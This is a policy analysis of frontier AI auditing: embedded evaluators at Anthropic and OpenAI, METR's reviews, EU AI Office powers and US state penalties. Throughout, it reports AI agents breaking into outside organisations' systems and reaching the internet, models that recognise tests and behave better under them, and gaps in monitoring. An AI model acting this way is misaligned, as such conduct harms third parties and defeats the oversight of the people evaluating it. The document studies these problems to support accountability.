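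| AI Act, systems under the AI Office | Commission | Provider | Commission |
| US listed companies | Independent directors | Company | PCAOB |
| Gujarat experiment | Researchers, by lot | Central fund | Engineering colleges |

From 2028, Illinois will require large frontier developers to hire their own auditors, so its system will initially be closer to the DSA's than to Gujarat's. Voluntary schemes such as the White House Accord also let the company choose its auditor. Under the Accord, the auditor reports to a committee of the company's board, much as in American financial audits, but no equivalent of the PCAOB oversees the auditor.

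Central payment would be fairly easy to copy. A state could charge each large developer a fee and pay the auditors from the proceeds, much as listed companies already fund the PCAOB. Developers might object that the state could then send a hostile auditor to a company it disliked. Choosing auditors at random from an approved list would protect developers from this, and would also protect the public from auditors who are friendly to the developer.

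Repeat measurements are harder to apply to AI audits because they require something measurable. Two people can sample the same chimney and compare numbers. An inspector could recalculate an impact ratio from the same applicant data, or compare a fresh sample of recordings with the transcription tool's summaries and count the missing negations. But if an auditor concludes that a developer's safety framework is "adequate", a second auditor can disagree in good faith, and there is no measurement on which to base a bonus for accuracy. To have auditors checked this way, legislatures would have to specify at least some tests with numerical results. That conflicts with California's policy of leaving the methods to developers, and the tests would need regular updates.

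### Too few auditors

Gujarat had enough audit firms to assign them to plants at random. Forty-two firms worked on the plants in the experiment in its first year, and more wanted to join the new system than it could use. Frontier AI has far fewer auditors to draw on. Brundage, who campaigns for frontier AI audits, admits that few people have both the technical and the auditing skills.

Each strict rule on auditor independence is reasonable, but together the rules may leave nobody who is both qualified and eligible. Suppose six organisations could competently audit a frontier developer, but two have recently sold it consulting, one gets much of its funding from people who own shares in the developer, and one audited it last year and must step aside. The lottery would then choose between only two, and the developer could probably guess the result.

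A small pool of auditors also weakens the threat of a ban. Arthur Andersen's collapse reduced the five largest accounting firms to four. When KPMG admitted in 2005 to selling illegal tax shelters, prosecutors settled with it for $456 million instead of taking it to trial. Many observers thought the prosecutors feared losing another large firm. If only three firms were competent to audit AI, a regulator would find it just as hard to disqualify one.

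EU rules already account for a shortage of assessors. The Commission can extend outside assessment to the listed uses that providers now assess themselves, but under Article 43 it must consider whether notified bodies have the capacity. The *Digital Omnibus* lets suitable notified bodies for products assess high-risk AI before they are separately designated under the AI Act, if they apply for designation by 28 January 2028.

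Rotation and random assignment therefore suit ordinary AI products, such as hiring and transcription tools, better than frontier models, at least for now. For frontier developers, paying auditors through a public fund and inspecting their work would require far fewer audit firms than rotation or random assignment. Requiring the regulator's consent before a developer can dismiss its auditor would require no additional firms, and it would have applied directly to a switch like X's. The inspectors should come from outside the market, as Gujarat's engineering colleges did, because an auditor who hopes to win a rival's client has a reason to find fault with the rival's work. Universities and public institutes could provide inspectors, but they would be recruiting from the same small group of experts.

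## Outside reviews of frontier AI companies

In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside researchers work in their offices and examine material that neither company publishes. Neither had a legal duty to do so. The researchers' work is close to an audit, although there are few agreed criteria to check a company against. Their findings depend largely on what the company lets them see.

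### What each depth of access can establish

| What the outsider gets | What this can establish | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| The public product | The product has a particular fault | Whether the company knew, and whether the model or a filter prevents a given misuse |
| The model without its safeguards | What the model can do if somebody gets around the safeguards | Abilities that the tests failed to bring out |
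| The model's internal workings | Some hidden abilities, and part of how the model reaches an answer | How the company trains, uses and watches the model |
| Company records and staff | Whether the company does what it claims | Anything the company hides or never recorded |

Anyone can test a public product. A researcher could play a thousand recordings to the hospital's transcription tool and count the missing negations. This would prove that the fault exists, but not that the model developer knew about it. If a chatbot refuses to help with a cyberattack, the researcher also can't tell whether the model lacks the skill or a filter blocked the answer. Testers therefore often use a version of the model without the safeguards, a practice that Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes as standard for cybersecurity tests.

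Outside testers can measure only the abilities that their tasks bring out. In June, METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model METR had tried had been able to solve. METR could not estimate an upper limit for the model's abilities because it did not have enough hard tasks ready.

In 2024, Stephen Casper, Carson Ezell and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors need to do more than send a model questions and read its answers. With the model's weights, a tester can calculate which changes to a question would most alter the answer, and so search for failures much more efficiently than by guessing which questions will cause them. The tester can also retrain the model briefly to see whether an ability that the developer had suppressed comes back. The paper argues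 that auditors should also have the developer's documentation, training data and internal test results.

Access has since improved, at least for a few organisations. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR use their most capable internal models. METR could also read the models' raw "chains of thought", the reasoning text a model produces while working on a task.

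Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that outsiders often tested only the finished model, shortly before release, whereas some of the worst risks may arise earlier, while the developer is using the model internally. Many risks also depend on the company's own procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model. For example, no examination of the finished GPT-5.6 Sol would have revealed that one OpenAI team had noticed agents reaching the internet in May and that the team handling the July alarm didn't know about it.

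Preparing records for an outside reviewer can expose gaps in a company's own search before the review begins. In July, Anthropic reported that its models had got into three organisations' systems. It then began assembling transcripts to share with METR and, before METR had analysed anything, found a batch that its own search had missed. The batch contained a fourth intrusion, from January 2026. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no further cases as serious.

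### The AI Assurance Levels

A hospital that reads "independently reviewed" on a developer's website can't tell whether the reviewer spent a week asking the model questions or a year reading internal records. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show this difference. It is the founding paper of AVERI, the institute that campaigns for such audits.

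| Level | What the auditor does | How far to trust the result | Recommended for |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Examines a particular system for a limited time, relying heavily on what the company provides | It mainly covers that system, and assumes the company was honest | All frontier developers, as a starting point |
| AAL-2 | Sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and looks at risks across the company | Further, though some trust in the company remains | The most advanced developers, as a near-term goal |
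| AAL-3 | Takes few assumptions for granted and covers the full range of systems, processes and risks | Much further | Nobody yet, because it isn't feasible |
| AAL-4 | Verifies continuously, in ways that a dishonest company could not defeat | It rules out significant deception by the company | Nobody yet, because it isn't feasible |

Suppose a developer claims to monitor all its internal agents. At AAL-1, an auditor might test the monitoring software that the developer provides. At AAL-2, the auditor could also check the logs and ask engineers whether anyone ever turned the software off. At AAL-4, the auditor would have to be sure that the developer wasn't running other agents on computers it had never mentioned, which is much harder because the developer's own records can't prove this.

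In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues put the best current practice at AAL-1. METR's later work inside Anthropic is probably closer to AAL-2, since METR can see internal systems and judge some company-wide risks. Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the model, information security, and social effects such as addiction to chatbots. But METR's published reviews from inside Anthropic concentrate on a small part of these risks.

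They also think an audit's conclusions should lapse when the facts behind them change. An auditor who approved the transcription tool in March could specify that the approval ends if the model developer updates the base model. The weekend update that broke the summaries would then have cancelled the approval, and the hospital would have had a reason to test again.

### METR inside Anthropic

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving a team of outside evaluators continuing, "employee-like" access. He compared them to the supervisors that regulators place in banks. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had started. Anthropic reasons that it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help criminals or competitors, so it lets outsiders see the material and publish their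 conclusions.

Six METR employees have desks and computers at Anthropic and can use its internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish but can require them to remove certain sensitive information.

This is a big change from how METR worked with Anthropic weeks earlier. To assess Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, METR (2026) relied mainly on what Anthropic supplied: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. METR had ten business days to run a few tests of its own. It was not paid, and Anthropic could edit the text before METR approved it.

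Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic's evaluators other than METR have less access and narrower rights to publish. Accenture also has a commercial partnership with Anthropic to help businesses adopt Claude. This partnership is hard to reconcile with the September open letter on embedded evaluators, which asked that evaluators have no other significant business with the company.

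METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) summarised the finding as development at twice the previous year's pace, despite Amodei's calls for a slowdown. METR published the finding even though it was awkward for Anthropic.

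Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could speed up other developers. METR was allowed to disclose the removal, and added a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It also noted that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have read it differently. Other outside experts cannot interpret this evidence themselves because they cannot see it.

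### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe as of July. Much of it concerns misalignment, in which a model pursues aims that its developer did not intend. The argument combines several claims:

- The models probably can't do much harm in secret.
- The misbehaviour that Anthropic already knows about would do little harm.
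- Severe misalignment that runs through all of a model's behaviour, and that Anthropic has not noticed, is very unlikely.
- If such misalignment did exist, Anthropic's precautions would be "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe.

Anthropic lists reasons why it might be wrong, including that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

METR published its review of this argument, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), on 20 October. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, under terms agreed before the October announcement. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

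The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk, but mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Agreement on these grounds soon becomes outdated, because each new model may be more capable. By the time the review appeared, METR had already assessed Mythos 5.1.

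The public version of Anthropic's report left out some examples that METR could read. These examples led Jurkovic and colleagues to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, which even a careful reader of the public report could not have known. This is good evidence that outsiders need private access, although the public still can't judge how much weaker the monitoring was.

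In May, METR had reached a similar verdict on an earlier risk report, from February. In that report, Anthropic argued that the risk of Claude Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low, based partly on a survey about how its staff used the model. METR (2026) thought the survey proved little, because it had too few respondents and people are bad at judging such things. It also noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still accepted the conclusion because other evidence had since appeared, but wrote that it would probably have disagreed on Anthropic's evidence alone.

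METR had much deeper access for its later review of the August report's section on automated research. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it again agreed that the risk was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold in July.

In all three reviews, METR accepted the company's conclusion but criticised the case for it. Those criticisms are most of what a regulator needs to know, and a headline saying that METR "agrees" with Anthropic would be accurate but leave them out.

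### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI says it has let outsiders test early versions of its models since GPT-4. On 12 September, Sam Altman pledged to match Anthropic's employee-level access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, describes four assessors who each have a defined task.

| Assessor | What it examines | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months, and two public reports |
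| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own alignment tests catch behaviour such as deception | Six weeks from early December, and one public report |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns by trial and reward | METR sets the priorities within that run. A second assessment, of monitoring, is planned |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | The main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, but Goodfire will also publish findings |

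Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the pilot's terms in unusual detail. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI supplies the computing power, devices and desks. OpenAI also approves the staff and decides on requests for more access, and Transluce will publish what access it requested and what it received. OpenAI can redact confidential information from the public reports and ask to delay publication. Transluce can take disputes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the unredacted findings.

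Transluce is not allowed to publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This is a serious gap, since a research model that OpenAI never planned to release did most of the damage in the attack on Hugging Face. If Transluce found similar behaviour in another internal model, the board committee would hear about it but the public would not.

Apollo Research's terms also cover what employees say. If an engineer mentions over lunch that someone switched off a monitor for a week, Apollo can't publish this unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, according to the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo calls its right to explain such limits an essential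 part of the agreement. OpenAI may not ask for a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable.

The rule protects OpenAI from gossip and may protect the engineer from the consequences of a careless remark. But it also leaves OpenAI with some control over evidence against it.

Nobody outside OpenAI seems to think the pilot delivers what Altman promised. Transluce itself described its access as "not comparable" to an employee's, and NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the programme much more restrictive than the pledge. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, thinks the pilot may well satisfy the White House Accord but not the pledge, though he is still glad it is happening. OpenAI and Transluce intend to follow the pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027.

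Anthropic gives one organisation, METR, broad access, so public scrutiny of the company depends heavily on METR's judgement. OpenAI gives narrower access to four organisations, which can disagree with one another but will each see only part of the company.

### What the laws require

Of the three state laws, only Illinois's SB 315 requires an outside audit. The auditor will check each large developer partly against that developer's own safety framework, so the developer writes most of the criteria.

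California's SB 53 requires large developers to disclose their use of outside evaluators but doesn't require them to use any, so a developer that had used none could presumably comply by reporting that. New York's RAISE Act takes much the same approach and doesn't require an audit either.

The EU AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them, but not to use outside evaluators. Developers that sign the Code of Practice agree to have qualified independent evaluators, as well as their own staff, test these models. They can skip the independent testing if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if they have searched properly and found nobody qualified. The second exception is sensible while there are so few evaluators, but a developer could abuse it by searching half-heartedly.

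Article 92 of the Act also lets the AI Office evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The Office can demand access, including to source code, and a developer that refuses risks a fine. Embedded assessors have no such power, and Anthropic and OpenAI would risk little more than embarrassment by ending their current arrangements.

### No agreed standard

Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is too early to talk about "verifying" what AI companies claim. She says the companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague to prove or disprove, and that there are no settled methods for measuring the risk. She proposes that outsiders investigate open questions as scientists do, and publish as much of the evidence as possible. Other companies could then copy what works, and other scientists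 could check whether the investigators were competent.

METR and Anthropic were both well informed but couldn't agree whether the models had crossed the early warning threshold, which supports her point. Anthropic chose the threshold, and its August report lists a change to the threshold for automated research since the previous report. In 2028, an Illinois auditor could face the same question of whether a model has crossed a threshold, with a penalty depending on the answer.

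The lack of a standard is a weaker objection to checking facts than to judging overall risk. An auditor can find out whether a developer monitored its agents last month, or whether it counted a blank survey answer as a "no", without a theory of catastrophe. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, told TechCrunch that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, EconoTimes reports. Laws could start with claims that two auditors can check separately and leave overall judgements of risk until the science is better.

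### Models that behave differently under test

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use. The effect on an evaluator's confidence is easy to calculate. Suppose a model misbehaves in none of *n* tests. If it behaves the same way in tests as in real use, a standard approximation allows 95% confidence that it misbehaves in fewer than 3/*n* of real tasks. If instead it recognises a share *a* of the tests and behaves well in all of those, only the remaining tests reveal anything, so

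upper limit on the real rate ≈ 3 / (*n* × (1 − *a*)).

After 3,000 clean tests, the limit is one task in 1,000 if the model never recognises a test, but one in 100 if it recognises 90% of them. The evaluator usually doesn't know how often the model recognises tests, so a long run of clean results can be much less reassuring than it looks.

This is a strong objection to relying on tests alone, and it strengthens the case for deeper access. Records of a model's real work inside the company are better evidence than tests, because the model had less reason to suspect it was being tested. Partly for this reason, Apollo Research will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's internal use of its models. It will also examine whether a model's written reasoning would reveal an attempt to subvert its controls. If the reasoning would not reveal one, evaluators would lose one of the best ways to estimate *a*.

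### Capture

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can withdraw its access at will. METR has also acknowledged that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and it works in a shared building that hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties to a client would have to step aside. Unlike the bank supervisors to whom Amodei compared the evaluators, METR has no regulatory authority and needs the company's invitation.

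The comparison with banks is indeed too generous. METR can embarrass Anthropic but can't order it to do anything.

The claim that METR isn't independent is harder to assess. METR has published several findings unfavorable to Anthropic, and it also found gaps in OpenAI's internal monitoring (Claims Journal, *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System*, 2026). An evaluator beholden to these companies would probably have been less critical. However, METR admitted in its report on the Hugging Face attack that it made some drafting decisions because it didn't want to discourage other companies from inviting investigators. An evaluator that depends on invitations has this incentive even if it takes no money.

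Goodfire is a clearer case. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying the company for over $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. He thinks Goodfire's work for OpenAI looks much like a contractor's. The work may be useful, but the public shouldn't count it as independent scrutiny.

The Gujarat trial suggests that auditors become more honest when the companies they audit neither choose nor pay them. The embedded schemes have largely solved the payment problem, but developers still choose their evaluators. A law could guarantee access for any accredited evaluator, so that a developer could not end an unwelcome review by withdrawing the invitation.

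### Leaks and redactions

Every outsider with access to training methods, model weights or security flaws could leak them or be targeted by a spy. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material only to part of the audit team, on the company's premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. This is already common in other industries. They also suggest letting an AI system summarise material that auditors may not see directly, but this needs more caution because METR found GPT-5.6 Sol describing another agent's deception too charitably.

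Companies mostly try to prevent leaks by redacting reports. Anthropic's concern about helping competitors goes beyond self-interest, since passing on faster training methods could speed up the whole industry. But the documents that describe a company's training methods often also contain the evidence that its safeguards work. If the company chooses the redactions, one that protects a secret can also hide a weakness in the safeguards.

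The right to disclose that a redaction mattered is a partial remedy, because readers learn to be careful but not in which direction they might be wrong. Brundage and colleagues propose giving complete reports to boards and, in some cases, regulators, with a shorter version for the public. Transluce's full report will go to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but the terms Transluce has published don't provide for sharing the report with any regulator.

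## What makes companies comply

A developer that invites evaluators into its offices is probably not the one most tempted to hide an accident. For the others, the law relies mainly on fear of punishment. In 1968 the economist Gary Becker described the calculation: a person thinking of breaking a rule weighs the gain against the penalty multiplied by the chance of getting caught. For a company with an incident that it has to report, hiding it saves money if

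p × S < C,

where p is the chance that the authority finds out, S is the sanction if it does, and C is what an honest report would cost in lost customers, delays and repairs.

A hypothetical developer has annual revenue of $20 billion, and an honest report would cost it $5 million. California could fine it at most $1 million per violation, while the EU could fine it up to 3% of turnover, or $600 million.

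| | Maximum fine | Expected fine at 10% detection | Expected fine at 50% detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capped fine | $1 million | $100,000 | $500,000 |
| 3% of turnover | $600 million | $60 million | $300 million |

Under the capped fine, hiding the incident is cheaper than reporting it even if the authority is certain to find out, but under the turnover fine it is cheaper only if the chance of discovery is below about 0.8%.

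But authorities rarely impose the maximum. If the EU usually imposed a twentieth of it, the developer would face a fine of $30 million. Hiding would then pay again at the lower detection rate, where the expected fine would be $3 million, but not at the higher one, where it would be $15 million. A huge maximum fine is therefore a poor substitute for detection. Fines are also only part of S. Losing its permits, for example, hurt Cruise far more than its fines did.

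Nobody knows how likely an AI incident is to come to light. For accounting fraud, the economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales estimated in 2023 that only about a third of cases at large American companies normally do. They based this on former clients of the audit firm Arthur Andersen, who came under extra scrutiny when it collapsed. The rate for AI could well be lower, because fewer outsiders see an accident on a developer's own test machines than see a listed company's accounts.

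### The AI Office's powers

The AI Office has "sole authority" to enforce the EU's rules on general-purpose models, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026). Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission, acting mostly through the Office, has been able to do four things:

- It can demand documents and other information from a developer. The Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer first, according to the text of Article 91 on ai-act-law.eu.
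- It can evaluate a model or appoint independent experts to do so. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets it ask for source code, model weights and every kind of access that the developer's own employees have. It can also make the developer switch off logging that would reveal what the evaluators tested.
- It can require a developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.
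- It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

*Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, reproduced on ai-act-law.eu, lists giving the Commission incorrect, incomplete or misleading information among the grounds for a fine. The maximum fine for a false answer is the same as for the violation it conceals. A developer that has kept an incident quiet must therefore disclose it when the Commission asks or risk a second fine.

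The Commission normally has five years from a violation to impose a fine. Each official step, such as a request for information, restarts this period, but the total cannot exceed ten years. In urgent cases, the Commission can order temporary measures, including keeping a model off the market, before opening formal proceedings.

Full enforcement begins only in August 2027 for models that were on the market before August 2025, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*.

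### The first requests

Before its powers began in August, the European Commission depended on AI companies' goodwill for access to their models. IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* reports that OpenAI offered access to a new model, while Anthropic declined a meeting about the cyber risks of its Claude Mythos model, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. A Commission spokesperson replied that the Commission would get access to Mythos, if needed, once those powers began.

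Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026) was published on 10 September, five weeks after the new powers took effect. Despite the timing, the threat of a fine may not have been why Anthropic gave access, because the company had already offered it to the EU's cybersecurity agency before August.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU, notes that they were titled "Simple request for information" but were more complex than the title suggests. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, providers of models with systemic risk got extra questions about their duties to assess and reduce those risks.

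Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, counted more than 30 recipients in the United States, Europe and Asia. Most of what is known about the contents comes from the commissioner in charge, Henna Virkkunen, who described them to a news site (in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). The safety questions covered:

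- how the developer stops people, or an AI, from stealing its models
- how much access it gives outside evaluators
- what it does with safety recommendations from outsiders
- how it monitors the use of a model after release

In October she added that the security questions also covered whether models run in environments they can't escape (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*).

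More than 30 companies had to explain how they comply with EU copyright rules. These were developers that had not published the required summary of their training data, or had not answered informal questions about copyright. The Commission sent safety questions to only some developers, because it was already in close contact with others.

It isn't entirely clear how soon the European Commission can fine a company that doesn't answer an information request. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can fine a company just for refusing a request. Euractiv reports that the Commission must first send a second request and can fine the company only if it still doesn't answer.

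### How far the OpenAI and Anthropic cases have got

OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily given the AI Office documents about their agents' break-ins. The Office found these insufficient and sent both companies requests for information, as Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026) reported on 12 October. The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, how they had affected the EU and how the companies had changed their safety practices. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor, according to Uuk.

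Euronews called this an investigation, as did Fischer and Presta, but the Commission told Bloomberg in December that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. Both descriptions are defensible, because the implementing regulation lets the Commission investigate before it formally opens proceedings. Only formal proceedings can lead to a fine for a violation. The account below of the stage reached relies mainly on Stanciuc (2026), *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*.

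| Step | Position on 6 December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Companies volunteer documents | Done |
| Commission requests information | Done. It is assessing the replies |
| Commission opens formal proceedings | Not yet. Bloomberg's sources expect this in December or January |
| Commission sends preliminary findings, and the company has at least 21 days to respond | Not yet |
| Commission imposes a fine or closes the case | Not yet |

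The break-ins happened during testing, so if proceedings open, the companies will probably rely on the disputed exclusion of unreleased research models from the Act's definition. Several lawyers told reporters in October that this exclusion means the Act doesn't cover testing. Virkkunen takes the opposite view, and *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (The News International, 2026) reports that she called the existing rules adequate for dealing with rogue agents.

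The Commission may have found a way to avoid the dispute over whether OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face attack. Bloomberg's sources said that the incidents could count as failures of risk assessment during internal research. Article 55 partly supports this because it requires developers to address systemic risks from the "development" of their models as well as from their sale and use. The argument is strongest for GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI was already selling. It is much weaker for the research model that did most of the damage, because the lawyers can argue that Article 55 covers only models that meet the definition.

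The dispute also affects what the Commission can ask, because it may request information only to assess compliance with the Act. A developer that believes the Act doesn't cover its tests could refuse to answer questions about them and let a court decide, but OpenAI and Anthropic both replied.

### American penalties

In California, New York and Illinois, the Attorney General enforces the frontier AI law and can seek penalties only from large developers. All three states cap the penalty for a first violation at $1 million. New York and Illinois raise the cap to $3 million for each later violation, while California keeps it at $1 million. Large developers have annual revenue above $500 million, so a single California fine is always less than 0.2% of a year's revenue.

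The total penalty depends on what counts as one violation. A developer that failed to report an incident, broke its own framework and then described both inaccurately might have committed three violations or many more, and no court has yet had to decide which.

Members of the public can't sue for these penalties. The patient who took the wrong drug could still sue for negligence or a defective product. A developer's broken promise might help her as evidence, but she would have to show that it caused her injury. Criminal law also offers little help against runaway agents. Fischer and Presta point out that the main federal hacking law requires proof that somebody intentionally got into a computer without permission, and nobody at OpenAI intended the attack on Hugging Face.

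The federal bill from Mark Warner and Brian Schatz would punish delay much more heavily. According to Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*, it proposes civil penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day. A developer that reported an incident 100 days late could owe $25 million. An advantage of daily fines is that a company that has already missed a deadline still saves money by reporting today instead of next month.

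### Attempts to override the state laws

No federal statute has displaced the three state laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump issued an executive order in which he set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court, directed the Commerce Department to list the most burdensome ones, and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states that have them.

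An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the task force has to persuade a judge that the law violates the Constitution or conflicts with a federal statute. California can keep enforcing SB 53 in the meantime unless the judge orders it to stop. The threat of losing broadband money may still discourage other states from passing similar laws.

Congress could override the state laws, as the Senate negotiators' draft would. Democrats won both chambers in the November elections (Uuk, citing the *Financial Times*), which probably makes an override without any federal duties less likely. Some Democrats might still accept an override in exchange for strict national rules. Developers subject to the New York and Illinois laws will probably have to comply from January.

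### Employees who speak up

Regulators seldom discover corporate wrongdoing on their own. Dyck, Morse and Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies and found that employees revealed 17% of them, auditors 10% and the Securities and Exchange Commission 7%. The German wiki fits this pattern, since Reuters got much of its story from unnamed OpenAI employees.

SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. Frontier developers may not punish them for reporting a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law to authorities or to certain people inside the company. Large developers must also give them an anonymous internal channel for reporting, with monthly updates. An engineer who maintains the test servers would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of illegal conduct. Most of this year's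 break-ins fell outside SB 53's definition of an incident, so keeping them quiet may not have been illegal, and an employee who told a journalist about one would have taken a real risk.

Contracts can silence staff. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise the company and threatened to take back their vested shares if they refused. It dropped the practice after a public outcry.

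The EU's general whistleblower law has covered violations of the AI Act since August 2026, and the AI Office runs an online tool for tips. This may do little to protect someone employed in San Francisco.

Rewards for whistleblowers seem to make a large difference. American law lets a person who exposes fraud against the government keep a share of the money recovered. Dyck, Morse and Zingales found that employees exposed 41% of the frauds in healthcare, where the government pays many of the bills, compared with 14% in industries where such rewards were generally unavailable. None of the three state AI laws offers a reward. A legislature that offered one would have to expect some weak or malicious tips, which take staff time to sort.

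### Complaints, records and false statements

The transcription firm can complain to the AI Office about the model developer, and Mätzler reports that the Office has opened a separate channel for such firms. If a complaint leads to proceedings, the Commission must hear from the firm before closing them. This right is useful, but a firm with twelve employees may hesitate to accuse the company whose model its product depends on. The hospital can use the Office's general complaint tool.

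The Act's scientific panel of independent experts can also send the Office a "qualified alert" about a model if a simple majority of its members agree, according to the panel's rules on EUR-Lex.

A complaint is worth little if the developer has already deleted the evidence. Existing duties to keep records are patchy:

| Rule | What the company must keep | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | The original text of anything it redacted from a published document | 5 years |
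| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Technical documentation | 10 years |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Automatic logs under its control | At least 6 months |

None of these rules requires a frontier developer to keep the transcripts of its tests. When Anthropic searched its records this summer, it eventually found an intrusion from January. A developer that deleted its test logs after six months could have lost that evidence before anyone looked.

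US federal law makes it a crime to destroy records to obstruct a federal investigation, even one that hasn't begun. Routine deletion with no investigation in mind is generally legal, so a developer that would rather not know what its records show has a reason to set short retention periods.

Lying to an authority is riskier than saying nothing, especially for individuals. In 2016 hackers took the data of 57 million Uber users and drivers while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating an earlier breach. Uber's head of security, Joe Sullivan, arranged to pay the hackers $100,000 and had them sign agreements that falsely stated they had taken no data. In 2022 a jury convicted him of obstruction and of concealing a crime. He got three years' probation. The case probably frightened security chiefs more than a corporate fine would have, because a company can't take on an employee's criminal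 conviction.

SB 53 doesn't penalize false statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. This exception protects developers who make honest mistakes, but it also gives them a reason to phrase their claims as opinions.

### Contracts, public buyers and insurers

Companies can enforce a standard faster than a regulator if they can refuse to do business with those that break it. In January 2009 the American payment processor Heartland announced that hackers had stolen card data from its network. Within two months Visa removed Heartland from the list of companies that met the card industry's security standard, and restored it only after a new assessment. Heartland also agreed to pay up to $60 million to banks that had issued Visa cards. No law set the standard, but Heartland couldn't process card payments without the card networks.

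Neither the hospital nor the transcription firm has such power over a model developer. Large cloud providers are the companies in the AI supply chain best placed to act like Visa, because many smaller AI firms depend on them, but several also sell AI models or own shares in developers. Heartland had also passed an outside assessment before the breach, so requiring audits by contract does not remove the audits' weaknesses.

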